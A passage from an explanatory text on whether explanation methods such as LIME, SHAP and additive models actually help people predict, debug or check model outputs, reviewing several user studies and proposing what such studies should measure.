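LIME had the highest rating but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. None of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant. The margins of error are wide, so the study can't rule out that LIME raised accuracy by ten points or lowered it by nearly as much.

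On the census data, LIME again had the highest rating, and it raised accuracy by 11.25 points, a significant improvement. One possible reason is that features such as education appear in every census record, so students could apply what they learned from one case to the next. The important words in one film review may not appear in another.

Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that students were more often right about an edited input when they had rated its explanation highly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A link could still exist, but ratings alone would be a poor way to choose a method.

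In one case, the explanations lacked the information students needed to predict the effect of an edit. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but changed the label to negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had given five words weights below 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91 that didn't depend on any of them. Students couldn't infer from those weights that changing three words could reverse the prediction. After seeing explanations from the various methods, they got this case right in only seven of 13 answers.

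The edited review is hardly natural English, and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that this was a common problem with their edits. Practitioners usually care more about realistic inputs, and the explanations might have worked better on those.

### Finding planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, published the same year, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model, an explanation tool and a census dataset with known problems. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature so people can see each effect on a chart. All 11 received a printed tutorial.

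| Problem in the data | How it appeared | Data scientists who identified it, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly filled values | For 10% of the high earners, the age was replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Redundant features | Two columns recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours were in bands such as 0–30 and 30–60 | 3 |
| Duplicate values | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were separate categories | 1 |

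The participants made 11 of 44 possible identifications, or 25 per cent, even though the questions pointed them to the affected features. For example, the researchers asked about the relationship between age and income, where the false ages made the model's predictions jump at age 38. Participants did better on two other tasks. Ten recognised a problem with using a model trained on 1994 data today, which requires little more than general knowledge, and eight could suggest improvements after looking at 20 misclassified people.

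Every group in the study used a tool, so the study can't show whether the tools helped. Participants did better with one tool than with the other, which suggests that the choice of tool matters, but each group was very small.

Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Across the two studies, they found that people trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available and produced charts. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious, and even when the researchers had altered the explanations so that they made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less often.

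This helps explain why satisfaction is a poor measure of success. Someone who misreads a chart and feels reassured may rate the tool highly, even though the explanation has made them less likely to look for the fault.

The results may not transfer directly to text, which has no named columns to check one by one. Faults in text are probably harder to find for that reason, though some could be easier to find when the subject is familiar.

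### Repairing a classifier

Some researchers have repaired a model by showing people explanations, collecting their feedback, and using software to update it based on that feedback. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 such studies.

In one of these studies, Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, experimented on the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". Crowd workers looked at LIME explanations of ten predictions and marked words that shouldn't have mattered. The researchers removed those words from the training data and retrained the model. They did this three times, and the model generalised better after every round.

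This is better evidence of usefulness than a high rating, because the study measured the model's performance on new data. It also shows that people without technical training can help to repair a model if they understand the subject. But the improvement came from the whole process, so to isolate LIME's contribution, the researchers would need a second group that chose words to remove after seeing the same posts without highlighting. That group might also have marked "Posting", since it is plainly part of a message header.

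Of the review's other studies, seven collected feedback from participants whom the researchers selected, three used crowd workers and four simulated the feedback. One didn't report how it obtained the feedback. A simulation can show that correct feedback would improve a model, but not that people would provide it after looking at an explanation.

Thirteen of the 15 studies covered text classification, and only two used pretrained language models such as BERT. None dealt with summarisation or translation. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni selected only studies that both revealed and fixed bugs, so their collection shows that repair is possible in some cases, but not how often explanations lead to it.

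A practitioner who couldn't retrain the newsgroup classifier could still remove message headers from its input. This wouldn't correct what the classifier had learned, but it may be good enough.

### Helping people check a verdict

In a more recent experiment, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) asked 208 crowd workers to judge a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims. The researchers knew that half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

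Everyone could see how certain the model was and open two evidence documents on the same page. One group also saw written reasons for the verdict, a second saw written reasons for the certainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty.

| Result | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty | No written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
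| Used the verdict when it was incorrect | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Average helpfulness rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Participants found both kinds of written reasons more helpful than the restatement. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they relied on the model, whether the model was right or wrong.

The written reasons may still have saved effort, because people who had them opened fewer documents and relied on the model about as accurately. Some participants also used the reasons to spot errors in the model's logic, but on average this didn't help them reject more incorrect verdicts.

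Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8 per cent of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Warren and colleagues plausibly conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the model, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without it. The results do suggest that people use evidence more when it is easy to reach. Only three participants opened none of the documents, whereas people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources 10 to 28 per cent of the time.

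Evidence can also mislead people. The researchers withheld the names of the sources, and some participants judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics, so a false document with precise figures could have persuaded them.

These participants were in the position of end users, whose needs differ from a developer's because they have to decide whether to accept one output. A reader who doubts the summary's claim about the chair can check it against the relevant paragraph without knowing how the model works. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that an explanation may not have to be faithful to the model when a user only wants to know whether to rely on its output.

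Evidence helps a developer in the same way, but only partly. The paragraph about Lindt proves that the summary is incomplete, but it doesn't show why the model left her out.

### What a useful study should measure

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that studies with people should measure whether explanations improve performance on a specific task, not just whether users find them plausible, satisfying or faithful. A study should state who the users are, what they are trying to do and what counts as success. For example, the claim that an explanation "helps trust" is too vague to test, but a study could disprove the claim that it "helps developers identify which of four causes produced an omission".

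Their checklist for research papers has five requirements: a clear definition of what the explanation is for, claims that an experiment could refute, a suitable test of faithfulness, a concrete use, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. They admit that no single paper may satisfy all five. Of the 617 conference papers in their review, 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness and 11 per cent included a user study. User studies are more common in research on human-computer interaction, which the review didn't cover.

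User studies are slow and expensive, so Moshkovitz and colleagues also suggest using automatic scores as substitutes if researchers first show that the scores predict people's performance on the task. Comprehensiveness would be a reasonable substitute for user studies of diagnosis if explanations that scored higher on it helped developers find more faults in a model. Without such a check, researchers could improve a method's score without making the method more useful.

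Each of the studies above meets only some of these standards. Kaur and colleagues used data scientists and known problems but had no unaided group. Hase and Bansal compared performance with and without explanations, but their students weren't looking for a fault. The repair experiment with LIME had a practical outcome but didn't separate the value of the explanations from the value of the participants' own knowledge.

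### Large benefits on a few faults

Supporters of explanation methods can reply that average results hide large benefits for particular faults. Suppose that one fault in ten is a shortcut, such as reliance on a single word, and that a heat map raises the share of shortcuts practitioners find from 20 to 80 per cent. If it makes no difference to the other faults, the average improvement is

0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

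A study with margins of error as wide as those in the film-review experiment would probably miss this, but the heat map would still greatly help a team whose model had learned a shortcut.

Some evidence supports this argument. LIME found most of the planted tokens in the shortcut benchmark described earlier, and it exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that the debugging method FIND worked better on significant bugs, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on less obvious ones, such as a change in the type of product reviewed.

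But a method that highlights the right word helps only if the practitioner recognises what the highlight means. The false ages in the census study produced a visible jump in the model's predictions, and seven of the 11 data scientists still failed to identify the problem. Benchmarks that check only the highlighted words do not test whether practitioners can recognise the problem.

An average can also hide harm. If the same heat map lowered the success rate on the other nine-tenths of faults by five points, perhaps by drawing attention to irrelevant words, the overall gain would fall to 1.5 points. Researchers should therefore report results for each type of fault and choose the types before they see the data. Otherwise, they could test 20 types and emphasise one that improved by chance.

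The argument gives practitioners a reason to match the method to the fault they suspect. If the summariser started adding the same false sentence whenever a report contained a particular heading, attribution might quickly reveal the heading, and deleting it would test whether it was the cause. There is much less reason to start with a heat map for the missing auditor, where no single word is the obvious cause.
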